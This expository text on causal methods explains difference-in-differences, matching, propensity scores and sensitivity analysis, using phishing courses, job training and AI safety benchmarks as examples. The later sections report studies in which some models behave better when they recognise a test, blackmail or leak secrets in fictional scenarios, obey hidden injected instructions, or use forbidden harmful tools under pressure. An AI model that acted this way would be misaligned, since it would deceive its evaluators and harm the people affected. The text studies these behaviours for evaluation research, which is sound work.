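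A single pair of scores, one from before training and one from after, can still mislead. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) covers 150 fine-tuned checkpoints and reports that the random seed used in training and the amount of randomness in the model's answers both shifted measured safety, often substantially. If a developer gives extra safety training to whichever checkpoint did worst on one noisy test, its score will tend to improve on the next test even if the training had no effect.

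Difference-in-differences is useful for measuring the effect of one part of the training data. A model gets better at predicting almost all text as it trains, so its improvement on a particular passage does not show that it memorised that passage. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2024), an early use of the method on language models, treats passages of text as the units. A passage counts as trained once the model has processed it, and passages held out of training form the comparison group.

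For passages that the model processed at step g, they estimated memorisation at a later checkpoint c as

(Y_c − Y_{g−1} for the trained passages) − (Y_c − Y_{g−1} for the held-out passages)

where Y measures how well the model predicts a passage. Parallel trends here means that, without training on them, the model's predictions would have improved equally on both sets. This is far more believable than it was for job training, because developers shuffle the data before training, which makes the order close to a lottery. A plain comparison after training would then be unbiased too, but subtracting the earlier score makes the estimate more precise. It also allows for some lasting differences between the two sets.

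Lesci and colleagues applied this method to Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They scored 14,300 training passages and 2,000 held-out ones at 96 points in training. Larger models memorised more and kept it longer, while the smallest showed no lasting memorisation. By the end of the first pass through the data, many passages had left no detectable trace, and those processed last had left the strongest traces. The results are averages over groups of passages, so they cannot show whether a model memorised any single passage. They also come from only one family of models, trained on English text.

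Training on some texts can also improve a model's predictions of texts it never saw. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, measured this by repeating a stage of training for OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The stage used 50 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They formed 7,814 pairs of similar documents and randomly chose one document from each pair to insert into the training data. The institute's original run, which did not include these insertions, served as the control.

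They then compared the two runs' predictions for each document, and subtracted the held-out document's result from its inserted partner's. Among 4,832 pairs that the model had not seen before, inserting a document once made each of its tokens about 2.2% more probable on average. But scientific papers that were never inserted also became about 4.3% more probable, probably because the model had trained on other papers like them. Without the held-out documents, this wider improvement would have looked like memorisation.

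The same thing could happen in a study of safety training. A researcher might leave one type of harmful request out of the training and use it as the comparison. If the model also learned to refuse that type, as its developer would hope, the difference would understate the total effect of the training.

Researchers can also measure differences between models instead of between dates. Nik Khah (2026), in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, ran 747 sentences from six novels through models from the OLMo 2 and Pythia families and counted how often each sentence appeared in each family's training data. Within a novel, the family with more copies of a sentence predicted it slightly better, with a correlation of only −0.08 between extra copies and prediction error for the 7-billion-parameter pair. Between novels the correlation was −0.94, but with just six novels, this may well reflect how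 each family handles an author's style rather than memorisation.

### Variables that training may have changed

Baseline measures are useful for adjustment because training normally cannot affect them. A *post-treatment variable*, measured after training began, may reflect part of the training effect, so adjusting for it can remove a real effect or create a false one.

Suppose the invented company randomly selects 2,000 of its staff for a course that teaches them to check the sender's address. Staff who check click on 5% of fake emails, and staff who don't check click on 25%. If 60% of trained staff and 20% of untrained staff check, their click rates are 13% and 21%, so the course cuts clicking by 8 percentage points. Adjusting for checking would reduce the estimated effect to zero, because trained and untrained staff with the same checking habit click at the same rate, and the course works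 by changing that habit.

Suppose instead that the course has no effect on clicking but helps people pass a security quiz. Each group has 1,000 careful people, who click 5% of the time, and 1,000 careless people, who click 25% of the time. Without the course, 600 careful and 200 careless people pass. With it, 900 careful and 600 careless people pass.

| Quiz result | Trained: people | Trained: click rate | Untrained: people | Untrained: click rate |
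|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 1,500 | 13.0% | 800 | 10.0% |
| Failed | 500 | 21.0% | 1,200 | 18.3% |
| Everyone | 2,000 | 15.0% | 2,000 | 15.0% |

The course now looks harmful both among those who passed the quiz and among those who failed, although it changed nobody's clicking. People who passed without the course tend to be more careful than those who passed with it, and people who failed despite the course tend to be less careful than those who failed without it. Adjusting for the quiz result therefore means comparing more careful people with less careful ones, even though the company assigned the course at random.

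Such variables are easy to include by accident. Ho and colleagues adjusted for how often each employee had already clicked during the study. From the second month on, training could have influenced that count, so adjusting for it might hide part of the training's effect. Adjusting for the capability scores of finished AI models carries the same risk, because post-training may have changed those scores.

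### When training changes how a model takes the test

A base model may have the knowledge to answer a question and still fail to answer in the required form. Suppose a base model and its post-trained version both have the knowledge to answer 70% of the questions on a multiple-choice test, but the base model gives a usable answer only half the time. It scores 35% and the trained version scores 70%, although training added no knowledge. On a safety test, this failure can instead favor the base model, which may look safe because it rambles instead of answering a dangerous question.

 

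One response is to teach every checkpoint the format first. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) gave each raw checkpoint a small amount of instruction training before measuring it, because the checkpoints followed instructions too weakly to be tested directly with reliable results. The baseline is then a lightly trained model rather than the original one, and it includes the effects of any safety examples in the instruction data.

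Another response is to skip the written answer and check which option the model rates as most probable. But the scoring method can matter more than the training. Parupudi (2026), in *There Is No Neutral Harness*, gave 12 models the same 3,679 questions under 26 reasonable set-ups, varying the order of the options, the wording of the prompt and the scoring method. One model, gemma4-31b, scored from 31% to 89%. The scoring method made the most difference. All 12 models had already received instruction training, so the study does not show how base models would respond. Still, scoring a base model one way and its trained version another could produce a large false effect.

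The choice of test also matters. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) describes a Llama model with 8 billion parameters that researchers fine-tuned on school mathematics. The fine-tuned model was less harmful than the initial model on one safety benchmark, SORRY-Bench, and more harmful on another, BeaverTails-Intent.

*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) measures how much leaked answers raise test scores by comparing two trained versions of each model, rather than a trained model with an untrained one. Both versions were trained in the same format, but each was given the answers to a different half of the tasks. For every task, then, one version had seen the answer and the other had only practiced the format. Seeing the answers raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 points. On tasks whose answers they had not seen, the models scored about 25%, the same as guessing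 among four options, so practice with the format alone had not helped.

Measuring before and after training does not solve the problem of models recognising tests if the training makes them better at it. Recognition can change between versions of a model, as it seems to have done with Mythos 5.2. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of cases when it recognises a test and in 20% when it does not. If training raises recognition from 30% to 90% of test cases and changes nothing else, measured misbehaviour falls from 14.6% to 3.8%, while behaviour outside tests stays the same.

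## Matched comparison groups and statistical adjustment

People who enrol in a course often differ from their colleagues in job, age, experience and past results, and any of these can affect how they behave later. Matching deals with several such differences at once by comparing trained people with untrained people who looked similar before the training began.

### Matching step by step

Suppose an employer wants to know whether a voluntary phishing course worked. It could go about it like this:

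1. Choose the characteristics to match on. They should be fixed before training and likely to affect both who enrols and who clicks, such as a person's job and past clicks.
2. For each trained person, find one or more untrained people with the same or similar characteristics. Set aside untrained people who resemble nobody in the trained group.
3. Check *balance*, meaning that the two groups now have similar characteristics, and *overlap*, meaning that every kind of trained person has untrained counterparts. If some trained people have no counterpart, drop them and report that the result does not cover them.
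4. Compare the outcomes of the two groups. The difference estimates the effect on the trained.

It is safest to finish the first three steps before looking at any outcomes. Otherwise the employer could keep changing the match until the course looked good.

Exact matches quickly become scarce as the list of characteristics grows. *Experimentally Validated Digital Twins* (Chetty, Fogel and colleagues, 2026), a study of US job training, considers matching people on their earnings in each of five years (grouped into ten bands), their industry in two years and their county. That would create about 10 trillion combinations, so almost nobody would have an exact match, even in a dataset covering every adult in the country.

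### The propensity score

One way round this is to match on a single number. The *propensity score* is the probability that someone with characteristics X gets trained:

e(X) = Pr(trained | X)

Paul Rosenbaum and Donald Rubin proved in 1983 that if matching on a set of characteristics would remove selection bias, then matching on the propensity score alone would too. In a training study, this score is the probability of enrolling given those characteristics. Researchers rarely know it, so they estimate it with a model of who enrolled.

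In a new example, a company has 4,000 staff, split by workplace (office or warehouse) and by whether they clicked on last year's fake email, with 1,000 people in each of the four groups. Office staff are keener to enrol in the course than warehouse staff, and people who avoided the email are keener than people who clicked on it. The course cuts clicking by a fifth in every group.

| Job and last year's result | Trained: people | Trained: click rate | Untrained: people | Untrained: click rate | e | e / (1 − e) |
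|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office, did not click | 800 | 4% | 200 | 5% | 0.8 | 4 |
| Warehouse, did not click | 500 | 8% | 500 | 10% | 0.5 | 1 |
| Office, clicked | 500 | 16% | 500 | 20% | 0.5 | 1 |
| Warehouse, clicked | 200 | 24% | 800 | 30% | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| Everyone | 2,000 | 10% | 2,000 | 20% | | |

The raw gap is −10 points. The gaps within the four rows are −1, −2, −4 and −6 points, and their average, weighted by the number of trained people in each row, is −2.5. This is the effect on the trained, and the other 7.5 points of the raw gap are selection bias.

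The two middle rows have the same score, although the people in them have different jobs and records. Pooling them gives click rates of 12% for the trained and 15% for the untrained. The gap of −3 percentage points is the average of the two rows' separate gaps, so pooling doesn't change the estimate.

*Inverse-probability weighting* uses the score without forming any pairs. It keeps all the untrained people but counts some more heavily than others, so that together they resemble the trained group. For the effect on the trained, each untrained person gets the weight

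w(X) = e(X) / (1 − e(X))

and the estimate is the trained group's average outcome minus the weighted average of the untrained. In the example, the 200 untrained people in the first row count as 800, and the 800 in the last row count as 200. The weighted untrained click rate is 12.5%, which again gives −2.5 points.

For the average effect over all staff, trained people get the weight 1/e(X) and untrained people get 1/(1 − e(X)). This gives an effect of −3.25 points, because the warehouse staff who clicked last year would benefit most and rarely enrol.

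### Doubly robust estimation

Another approach is to model the outcome instead of the enrolment. Suppose m(X) is the predicted outcome of an untrained person with characteristics X. The average difference between each trained person's actual outcome and m(X) also estimates the effect on the trained.

*Doubly robust* estimation combines the two models. With N_T trained people, the estimate is

(1/N_T) × [sum over trained people of (Y − m(X))] − (1/N_T) × [sum over untrained people of w(X)(Y − m(X))]

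The second part measures the prediction error for untrained people who resemble the trained ones and corrects the first part for it. The resulting estimate is accurate in large samples if either model is correct.

If the outcome model wrongly predicts a 20% click rate for everyone, the first part is 10 − 20 = −10 points. With the correct weights, the untrained people click 7.5 points less than predicted, so the estimate is −10 − (−7.5) = −2.5 points. If the outcome model is right but the scores are wrongly set to 0.5 for everyone, the first part is −2.5. The predictions are correct in every row, so the second part is zero whatever the weights, and the estimate is again −2.5. If both models are wrong in these ways, the estimate is −10, the same as the raw gap.

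Many recent studies use a version called *double/debiased machine learning*, in which both models are fitted with machine learning. The researchers split the people into groups and predict each group's outcomes with models fitted to the other groups, so that a model cannot memorise the people it makes predictions about.

### What the data cannot confirm

All these methods depend on the same assumption:

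E[Y(0) | trained, X] = E[Y(0) | untrained, X]

This extends the ignorability assumption from the baseline to everything in X. The assumption is now that trained and untrained people who match on all of X would have done equally well without training. Economists usually call this *unconfoundedness*. The assumption fails if something unmeasured, such as motivation, affects both who enrols and how they behave afterwards.

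Matching and adjustment assume that the groups have no unmeasured differences that affect the outcome. Nobody can test this assumption directly, and good balance on the measured variables does not confirm it. If more conscientious office staff are more likely to enrol in training, the trained and untrained groups can match perfectly on job and past clicks on phishing emails and still differ in conscientiousness.

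A *placebo test* can give a warning, however, by applying the same method to an outcome that training cannot have affected, such as earnings before the course. Imbens and Xu (2024), in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*, recommend such tests as a routine check. A large placebo effect suggests that the groups still differ in something that matters. A small one is reassuring, but the test can miss a confounder that appeared later.

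### LaLonde's test

Job training offers a stronger check, because some programmes have admitted people by lottery. In 1986 the economist Robert LaLonde used one of them, the National Supported Work programme, to test the statistical methods of the time. The programme gave work experience to Americans with very poor job prospects. The men were mainly former addicts, ex-offenders and early school leavers, and the women were on welfare.

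The lottery's result served as the benchmark. LaLonde then set aside the people who had lost the lottery and replaced them with people from two national surveys, the Panel Study of Income Dynamics (PSID) and the Current Population Survey (CPS). A good method should have given about the same answer with either comparison group. For men, these were some of the estimated effects on 1978 earnings, in 1982 dollars:

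| Method | Lottery controls | PSID | CPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | +886 | −15,578 | −8,870 |
| Adjusting for age, schooling and race | +798 | −8,067 | −4,416 |
| Subtracting 1975 earnings (difference-in-differences) | +847 | +425 | +1,714 |
| Regressing on 1975 earnings | +897 | −2,380 | −1,543 |
| Adjusting for all measured characteristics, including 1975 earnings | +662 | −1,228 | −805 |

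The choice of method made little difference to the estimates with the lottery controls, but with the survey comparison groups, most methods made a helpful programme look harmful. Difference-in-differences got the sign right, but with the PSID group its estimate fell from +$425 to −$749 when LaLonde also adjusted for age. A researcher without the lottery results would have had no good reason to prefer either figure, and LaLonde found that standard checks of model fit gave little guidance.

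The women's results were better but still erratic. The benchmark was $851, and the fullest regressions gave $2,097 with the PSID group and $1,041 with the CPS group.

Poor overlap was one reason for the failures. The men in the programme had earned about $3,100 on average in 1975, compared with $13,700 in the CPS group and $19,100 in the PSID group. Only 17% of them were married, compared with 71% and 87%. A linear regression can still produce an estimate, but it predicts what poor, unmarried men would have earned partly from the earnings of better-off, married men.

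### Matching on the same data

Dehejia and Wahba (1999), in *Causal Effects in Nonexperimental Studies*, reanalysed LaLonde's data using propensity scores. They wanted two years of pre-programme earnings, so they kept only the men whose 1974 earnings were known or who had been out of work before the lottery. That left 185 trained men and 260 lottery controls, with a benchmark of $1,794. They discarded survey respondents whose scores were below the lowest score among the trained men, and compared the trained men with the remaining respondents who had similar scores. Their estimates came close to the benchmark.

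This result did a lot to make matching popular. But Smith and Todd (2005), in *Does Matching Overcome Lalonde's Critique of Nonexperimental Estimators?*, found that the estimates depended heavily on which variables went into the score and which men were in the sample. Dehejia (2005), in *Practical propensity score matching*, replied that each combination of trained and comparison groups needs its own model of the score. That is a fair point about technique, but a researcher without a lottery has no benchmark for checking whether the new model is better.

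Imbens and Xu's reassessment mostly supports the critics. They applied nine adjustment methods, from plain regression to doubly robust machine learning, to the men in Dehejia and Wahba's sample. With the CPS comparison group, all nine gave positive estimates. After Imbens and Xu removed people without good counterparts, the estimates moved closer together and centred on the benchmark, which was $1,911 for the men who remained.

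With the PSID group, removing people without counterparts again brought the estimates closer together, but all of them were now negative, while the lottery estimate was +$306. The samples were small enough that chance could explain that difference. In LaLonde's original, larger sample of men, most of the estimates were also negative. The combination of sample and comparison group that made matching famous seems to have been lucky.

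The placebo test would have shown the bias. Imbens and Xu estimated the programme's "effect" on 1975 earnings, before any of these men had enrolled. The estimate was roughly zero with the lottery controls, but large and negative with either survey, whichever method they used and even after they had improved the overlap. Better overlap makes the estimates from different methods more similar, but they can still all be wrong.

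### Thirty-seven trials and the tax records

LaLonde's data came from one programme and two surveys, with at most about 16,000 men in each comparison group. Chetty and colleagues repeated the exercise with 37 randomised trials of 24 US training and employment programmes, run between 2000 and 2019, and with tax records covering 327 million adults. The trials included 21,092 programme participants.

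For each trial, the researchers used tax records to find comparison people of similar ages in the same counties as the participants. They trained a machine-learning model on these people's data to predict later earnings from five years of earnings and employment, recent industries, family circumstances and neighbourhood. They then used the model to predict what each participant would have earned without the programme. They estimated the propensity score with a second model and combined the two models' estimates using the doubly robust formula. Neither model used data from the people who had lost the lotteries.

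The outcome was average yearly earnings two to five years after enrolment, in 2025 dollars. For Year Up United, a one-year programme for disadvantaged young adults, the method gave an effect of $10,116 and the trial gave $9,627. The method and trial estimates were $8,497 and $8,747 for Per Scholas, a 15-week computing course, and $1,913 and $2,004 for a Los Angeles scheme that gave subsidised jobs to people on welfare.

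Across all 37 trials, the correlation between the two sets of estimates was 0.93. A high correlation does not rule out large errors when the true effects vary this much (the trials' own estimates ran from −$1,188 to $27,303), so the size of the errors is more informative. The typical difference between the two estimates was $2,333, calculated as the square root of the average squared difference. Part of that is chance variation in both sets of estimates. Removing it leaves a typical bias of $1,717:

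√(2,333² − 1,366² − 795²) ≈ 1,717

Here 1,366 is the typical sampling error in the average earnings of the lottery controls, and 795 is that of the predicted earnings.

The trials have no selection bias, but their typical sampling error was $2,126. A study based on tax records can usually include more participants than a trial, which reduces its sampling error. Allowing for this, Chetty and colleagues estimate that their method's typical total error is $2,073, about the same as a trial's. The method's error would be $2,257 if it had only as many participants as the trials.

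A joint test firmly rejected the hypothesis that the method had no remaining bias. It also missed much of Ashenfelter's dip, because earlier records cannot predict a sudden job loss. The model therefore overestimated what many adults would have earned in the enrolment year, but the error mostly disappeared later.

### What made the difference

To see why their results were so much better than LaLonde's, Chetty and colleagues tried versions of the older methods on the same 37 trials. This is the typical bias of each version, in dollars:

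| Characteristics used | Regression, small sample | Regression, large sample | Machine learning, small sample | Machine learning, large sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaLonde's | 4,485 | 3,746 | 3,397 | 3,279 |
| Dehejia and Wahba's | 3,960 | 3,753 | 2,971 | 2,907 |
| The full set | 3,365 | 2,698 | 2,769 | 1,717 |

The small sample resembles LaLonde's survey. The large one is a tenth of the US population, limited to people of similar ages in the participants' counties. Richer records, a flexible model and a large, well-chosen sample each reduce the bias, but none alone brings it below about $3,300.

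Work history was the most important information. Using it alone gave a typical bias of $3,822, compared with $10,603 for family circumstances and other demographics alone and $13,021 for neighbourhood alone. Sample size mattered less once the sample was fairly big, and using 1% of the population worked about as well as using all of it. The doubly robust correction added little, since the earnings model alone had a typical bias of $1,900.

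Chetty and colleagues limit their claim to similar programmes. To apply the $1,717 figure to a programme without a trial, they have to assume that the programme's bias comes from the same distribution as the biases in the 37 trials. They consider this plausible for career training that serves working-age adults with a job history and is not very selective. For health or education programmes, researchers would need a new set of trials.

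That caution seems right, because the bias varied even among these programmes. When the researchers left out the welfare-to-work and subsidised-job trials, the estimated bias dropped to zero. The $1,717 estimate has a standard error of $730, so the typical bias could plausibly be anywhere from a few hundred dollars to over $3,000. Nine of the 37 trials come from a single evaluation of Year Up United. Chetty leads Opportunity Capital, which uses these methods to invest in training programmes.

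### Why Facebook's data gave the opposite result

Large samples and flexible models are not enough by themselves. *Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) used both to study 663 randomised advertising experiments on Facebook. (This is a different Gordon from the one who studied repeat clickers.) The median experiment had over 7 million users, and the researchers had more than 5,000 characteristics for each user.

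In each experiment, Facebook randomly chose a group of users who could see an advert, and about three-quarters of them typically did. The researchers compared those who saw it with those who did not, as an advertiser without a control group would have to. They used matching on the propensity score and the same kind of doubly robust machine learning as Chetty and colleagues. The outcome was *lift*, the percentage by which the advert raised the share of users who took some action. These are the medians:

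| Action | Experiments | Propensity-score matching | Doubly robust machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early, such as viewing a product | 29% | 173% | 83% |
| Middle, such as adding it to a basket | 18% | 176% | 58% |
| Late, such as buying it | 5% | 64% | 24% |

Adjustment with machine learning came closer to the experimental result than the raw comparison did in about four-fifths of cases. But for late actions such as purchases, the median error after adjustment was still 57 percentage points, many times the true lift.

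Gordon and colleagues blame the data more than the models. Each time a user opens Facebook, an automated auction picks the adverts, partly by predicting who is likely to respond. These predictions change constantly, and Facebook does not normally keep all the information that went into each auction, so the researchers lacked much of what determined who saw the advert. Users who spend more time online also see more adverts, and they buy more online anyway.

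People who enrol in job training often have stalled careers, and five years of tax records capture much of this. The effects are also larger relative to the remaining bias. A remaining bias of $1,717 matters little for a programme that raises earnings by $10,000, but a much smaller bias can easily hide a 5% lift.

### How strong a hidden confounder would have to be

Most evaluators have no trials to compare their estimates with. *Sensitivity analysis* asks how strong an unmeasured confounder would have to be to explain away a result. In the simplest version, the confounder is a trait that people either have or lack, and

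bias = (difference in how common the trait is) × (effect of the trait on the outcome)

where the first term compares trained people with untrained people who have the same measured characteristics.

In the phishing example with four groups, the adjusted estimate was −2.5 points. Suppose some employees are conscientious in a way the records do not capture, and their click rate is 10 points lower as a result. If the course had no effect, conscientious people would have to be 25 percentage points more common among the trained than among untrained colleagues with the same job and record. If their click rate is only 5 points lower, the difference would have to be 50 percentage points.

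It can be hard to judge whether such numbers are realistic, so researchers often compare the hidden trait with one they have measured. If the company had adjusted only for people's jobs and ignored last year's clicks, the estimate would have been −8.0 instead of −2.5. Adjusting for last year's clicks therefore removes 5.5 points of bias, and a hidden trait that caused slightly less than half as much bias would erase the finding. One click is a fairly weak sign of how careless someone is, so the remaining differences in carelessness could well cause that much bias, and the company should not put much faith in its estimate of −2.5.

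In their own sensitivity analysis, Dehejia and Wahba found that changing the propensity score model made little difference to their estimates, but that the estimates were sensitive to the assumption that they had measured everything relevant.

The 37 trials allow a better-informed version, because they show how large the bias from hidden confounders tends to be. The estimated effect of Year Up United is nearly six times the typical bias, so a hidden confounder would have to be extraordinarily strong to explain it. The $1,913 estimate for the Los Angeles scheme is barely larger than the typical bias, so without the trial it would have been weak evidence that the scheme worked.

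Chetty and colleagues use similar reasoning to study why Year Up United works better in some places and years than in others. The estimated effect was $1,955 larger where the share of participants placed in the jobs they had trained for was 16 percentage points higher. They calculate that bias could account for at most $1,717 of this difference, even if it were perfectly correlated with the placement rate. But the $1,717 is itself uncertain, so in the worst case bias might explain the whole difference.

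### Few untrained people and thin records

LaLonde and his successors had few trained people and many untrained ones, so they could select only the best matches for comparison. With 185 trained men, cutting the comparison group from about 16,000 to the 185 best matches raises the standard error by only about 40%, if outcomes vary equally in both groups. Employers, by contrast, often have few untrained staff to choose from, because nearly everyone has taken the course.

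If 990 of the 1,000 office staff who did not click last year had enrolled, instead of 800, each of the remaining 10 would stand in for 99 trained colleagues. A single extra click among those 10 would move the estimate by about 4.5 points, more than the course's whole effect. If all 1,000 had enrolled, the weight would be infinite, and the company could not estimate the course's effect on them without extrapolating from other staff.

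Those 10 people would probably also be unusual. When almost everyone takes a course, the few who do not may be on long-term leave, about to resign or determined to avoid the course, and their personnel files may not record the reason.

Most employers also have only a few simulated phishing emails a year as a record of their staff's past behaviour, which is much less informative than the five years of income in tax records. The job-training results suggest that without a good history, adjusting for age, family and address does little to remove the bias. An employer with several months of results from before the course could at least run a placebo test by checking whether the method finds an "effect" in the last of those months. The employer can't use the $1,717 figure, because it describes earnings after job training. Measuring the typical bias in phishing studies would take a collection of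 phishing trials.

Both problems are likely to be worse for AI models. Researchers can match models on their base model and capability, but few comparable models lack safety training, and outsiders seldom have a record of how a model behaved before that training.

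## Comparing public AI models after adjusting for capability and origin

Researchers outside the AI companies can rarely train a leading model twice, once with safety training and once without. But they can give the same tests to dozens of released models and adjust the scores for size, general capability, base model or developer. In the simplest version they fit

safety score = a + b × capability + remainder

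A model's remainder is how much safer or less safe it is than other models of similar capability. It includes the effect of safety training and of everything else the equation leaves out. A large remainder shows that capability does not explain the model's score, but it does not show that safety training is the reason, since developers seldom publish how much safety training a model had.

### Safety scores that follow capability

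The adjustment matters because some safety tests largely measure capability. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, checked this with 26 chat models of the time:

1. They collected each model's scores on 12 capability benchmarks and put every benchmark on the same scale.
2. They computed the first *principal component*, the weighted sum of the 12 scores along which the models differ most. This sum, which captured about 71% of the variation between models, served as the capability score.
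3. They calculated the rank correlation between the capability score and each safety benchmark. It is 1 if both put the models in the same order, −1 if the orders are opposite and about 0 if they are unrelated.

The correlation was 0.79 for MT-Bench, in which a language model grades conversations, and 0.62 for Chatbot Arena, in which people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Developers used both as measures of alignment with human preferences. The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another, so these two tests correlated with capability about as strongly as the capability benchmarks did with each other. Ren and colleagues use "safetywashing" to mean presenting gains in capability as progress in safety.

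But a high correlation can have other explanations. If rich developers build bigger models and also do more safety training, capability and safety will rise together even on a perfect safety test, and adjusting for capability will then remove some of the effect of the training. Ren and colleagues point out that a low correlation does not show that a test is good either. A test that gave random scores would have a correlation of about zero.

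It is also unclear what a capability score measures. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that scores extracted from tables of benchmark results are often proxies for model size. Adjusting for "general capability" may therefore account for little more than size and fail to remove differences in training data quality.

### Four agent-safety tests on the same models

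Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran four safety benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models from nine developers, all released in 2024 or 2025. In R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents did and labels each one safe or unsafe. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test whether an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in the material it works with. AgentHarm tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks. The researchers measured each model's knowledge by averaging its standardised scores on two question sets, MMLU and GPQA.

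Their early results suggested a trade-off, as the models among the first seven that were better at recognising harmless records in R-Judge tended to do worse on AgentHarm, with a rank correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When the researchers drew sets of seven at random from the 18, a quarter had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. Even the result for 18 models is fragile, because leaving out a single developer's models could move it to anywhere between −0.22 and +0.39.

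To adjust for knowledge, Wang and colleagues ranked the models on two tests, removed the part of each ranking that knowledge predicted, and correlated what was left. More knowledgeable models did better on retail customer-service tasks (a correlation of +0.60), but after the adjustment no safety score was clearly correlated with success on those tasks. The study was too small to rule out a link, since it could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.62 or more.

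The strongest adjusted correlation, +0.72, was between AgentHarm and a test of *jailbreaks*, prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. Both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, so the correlation is good evidence that they measure the same thing, but not that either measures safety in general.

The correlation between knowledge and safety varied with the test and the set of models. Among the original 21 models with usable scores, more knowledgeable ones were more likely to blackmail someone or leak secrets in fictional scenarios (a correlation of −0.44 between knowledge and safe behaviour). Adding newer models, for a total of 40, weakened this correlation to −0.16 and raised the correlation between knowledge and resistance to jailbreaks from +0.08 to +0.34. Both changes were small enough to be due to chance.

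Comparing only models from the same developer removes the effect of whatever that developer's models have in common. Six developers had at least four models each. At Anthropic and OpenAI, the more knowledgeable models were safer on both tests, with correlations between +0.59 and +0.71. At Google, Meta and Mistral, they were less safe on both, with correlations between −0.40 and −1.00. Qwen's more knowledgeable models resisted jailbreaks better (+0.80) but blackmailed or leaked more often (−0.90).

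Weighted by the number of models, the averages are near zero, at −0.14 for blackmail and leaks and +0.26 for jailbreaks. But most of the individual figures mean little, because with four models, two unrelated rankings will match perfectly or be exactly reversed one time in 12.

Differences between developers were larger. After adjustment for knowledge, they accounted for roughly 34% of the variation in models' ranks on blackmail and leaks, and 57% on jailbreaks. Among three models with similar knowledge scores, OpenAI's o3-mini avoided blackmail and leaks in 99% of decisions, Grok-4.3 in 70% and DeepSeek-V3 in 19%. Wang and colleagues warn that none of their results are causal, so they don't establish that safety training produced these differences, though it is an obvious candidate. For example, the knowledge scores may not capture a model's ability to act as an agent.

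### When a weak model looks safe

No adjustment can repair a badly built score. R-Judge's headline measure, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. If a share π of the records is unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" gets

F1 = 2π / (1 + π)

In R-Judge π is 0.527, so this useless program scores 0.69, higher than five of the 21 real models.

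AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so an agent that tries and fails counts as safe. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the least capable of the 18 models, scored as the safest, but its score does not separate refusals from failed attempts.

InjecAgent's usual score leaves out invalid answers, and weaker models give more of them. Llama-3.1-8B gave valid answers to only 116 of 300 items and resisted the hidden instructions in 32% of those. Its score could be anywhere from 12% to 74%, depending on how one counts the invalid answers.

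One way to deal with this is to design a test in which ability hardly matters. In *PropensityBench*, Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025) gave agents a safe tool and a forbidden, harmful one, told them that either would complete the task, and made the safe tool fail every time. Messages then put the agents under growing pressure to finish. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro used the harmful tool in 79% of scenarios. Across models, the rate of harmful tool use had little to do with general capability. But it depended heavily on wording. Giving the harmful tools innocent names raised the rate for OpenAI's o4-mini from 16% to 59%, although the explicit warnings about their consequences stayed the same.

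### Removing model and language averages

When researchers test each model many times under different conditions, they can adjust for everything constant about a model without measuring any of it. Economists call this method *fixed effects*. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *XL-SafetyBench*, tested ten leading models in ten languages with jailbreaks tailored to each country. They also measured general knowledge with the same 500 questions in every language. That gives 100 pairs of a model and a language. For each pair, one can calculate

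adjusted score = score − model's average − language's average + overall average

which is how far the score departs from what one would expect of that model and that language.

Before the adjustment, attacks succeeded less often where knowledge scores were higher (a correlation of −0.47). Afterwards, the correlation was −0.03. The original correlation came mostly from some models, and some languages, having both higher knowledge scores and fewer successful attacks. A model that does unusually well on the knowledge questions in Turkish, for example, is hardly any better at resisting attacks in Turkish. The benchmark also measures how often a model notices a cultural taboo hidden in an ordinary request, and the correlation between that rate and knowledge scores fell from +0.84 to +0.23.

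Part of the fall may be noise, because removing the averages leaves only small differences in knowledge, and random error makes up a larger share of those. A more basic problem is that removing a model's average also removes most of the effect of its safety training, because that training is mostly the same whatever language the user writes in. Fixed effects therefore cannot measure how much safety training helped, though they can show that knowledge does not explain why a model is safer in one language than another.

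A few unusual models can also create a correlation. Across the ten models, those that resisted attacks better tended to notice more taboos, with a correlation of −0.74 between successful attacks and taboos noticed. Two of the three open-weight models, Llama-4-Maverick and Mistral-Large-3, each failed to resist more than 90% of attacks and rarely noticed taboos. Among the seven closed models, the correlation was −0.27, which could easily be due to chance.

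The selection of attacks may also favour some developers. Choi and colleagues kept only attacks that had worked on at least one of three older models, two from OpenAI and one from Google. On average, these attacks succeeded 47% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.4, 43% against Google's Gemini-3.1-Pro and 6% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. If models from the same developer share weaknesses, part of the gap between Claude and the other two comes from this selection. The researchers acknowledge that the filter may affect models differently.

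### The base model as a shared cause

Thousands of public models are fine-tuned versions of a few base models, so a model's strengths may come from its base rather than from its fine-tuning. Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*, account for this with a three-layer causal model. The base model influences a few underlying capabilities, fine-tuning changes those capabilities, and the capabilities determine the benchmark scores. The base model is a confounder because it affects every capability and can make two of them correlate even when neither influences the other.

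The researchers took their data from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public table with scores for 4,576 models on six benchmarks. The table has a column for each model's base, but the model listed there is often itself a fine-tuned version of another model, so the researchers had to work out the original base. They did this for 3,360 models and used more than 1,500 of them in their main analysis.

Jin and colleagues found that the pattern of scores depended on the base model. For five of the eight most common bases, the scores of the fine-tuned versions varied together in much the same way, while the other three had their own patterns. When they hid some scores of models built on Qwen2.5-14B and tried to predict them, they did better using only other models with that base than using the whole leaderboard.

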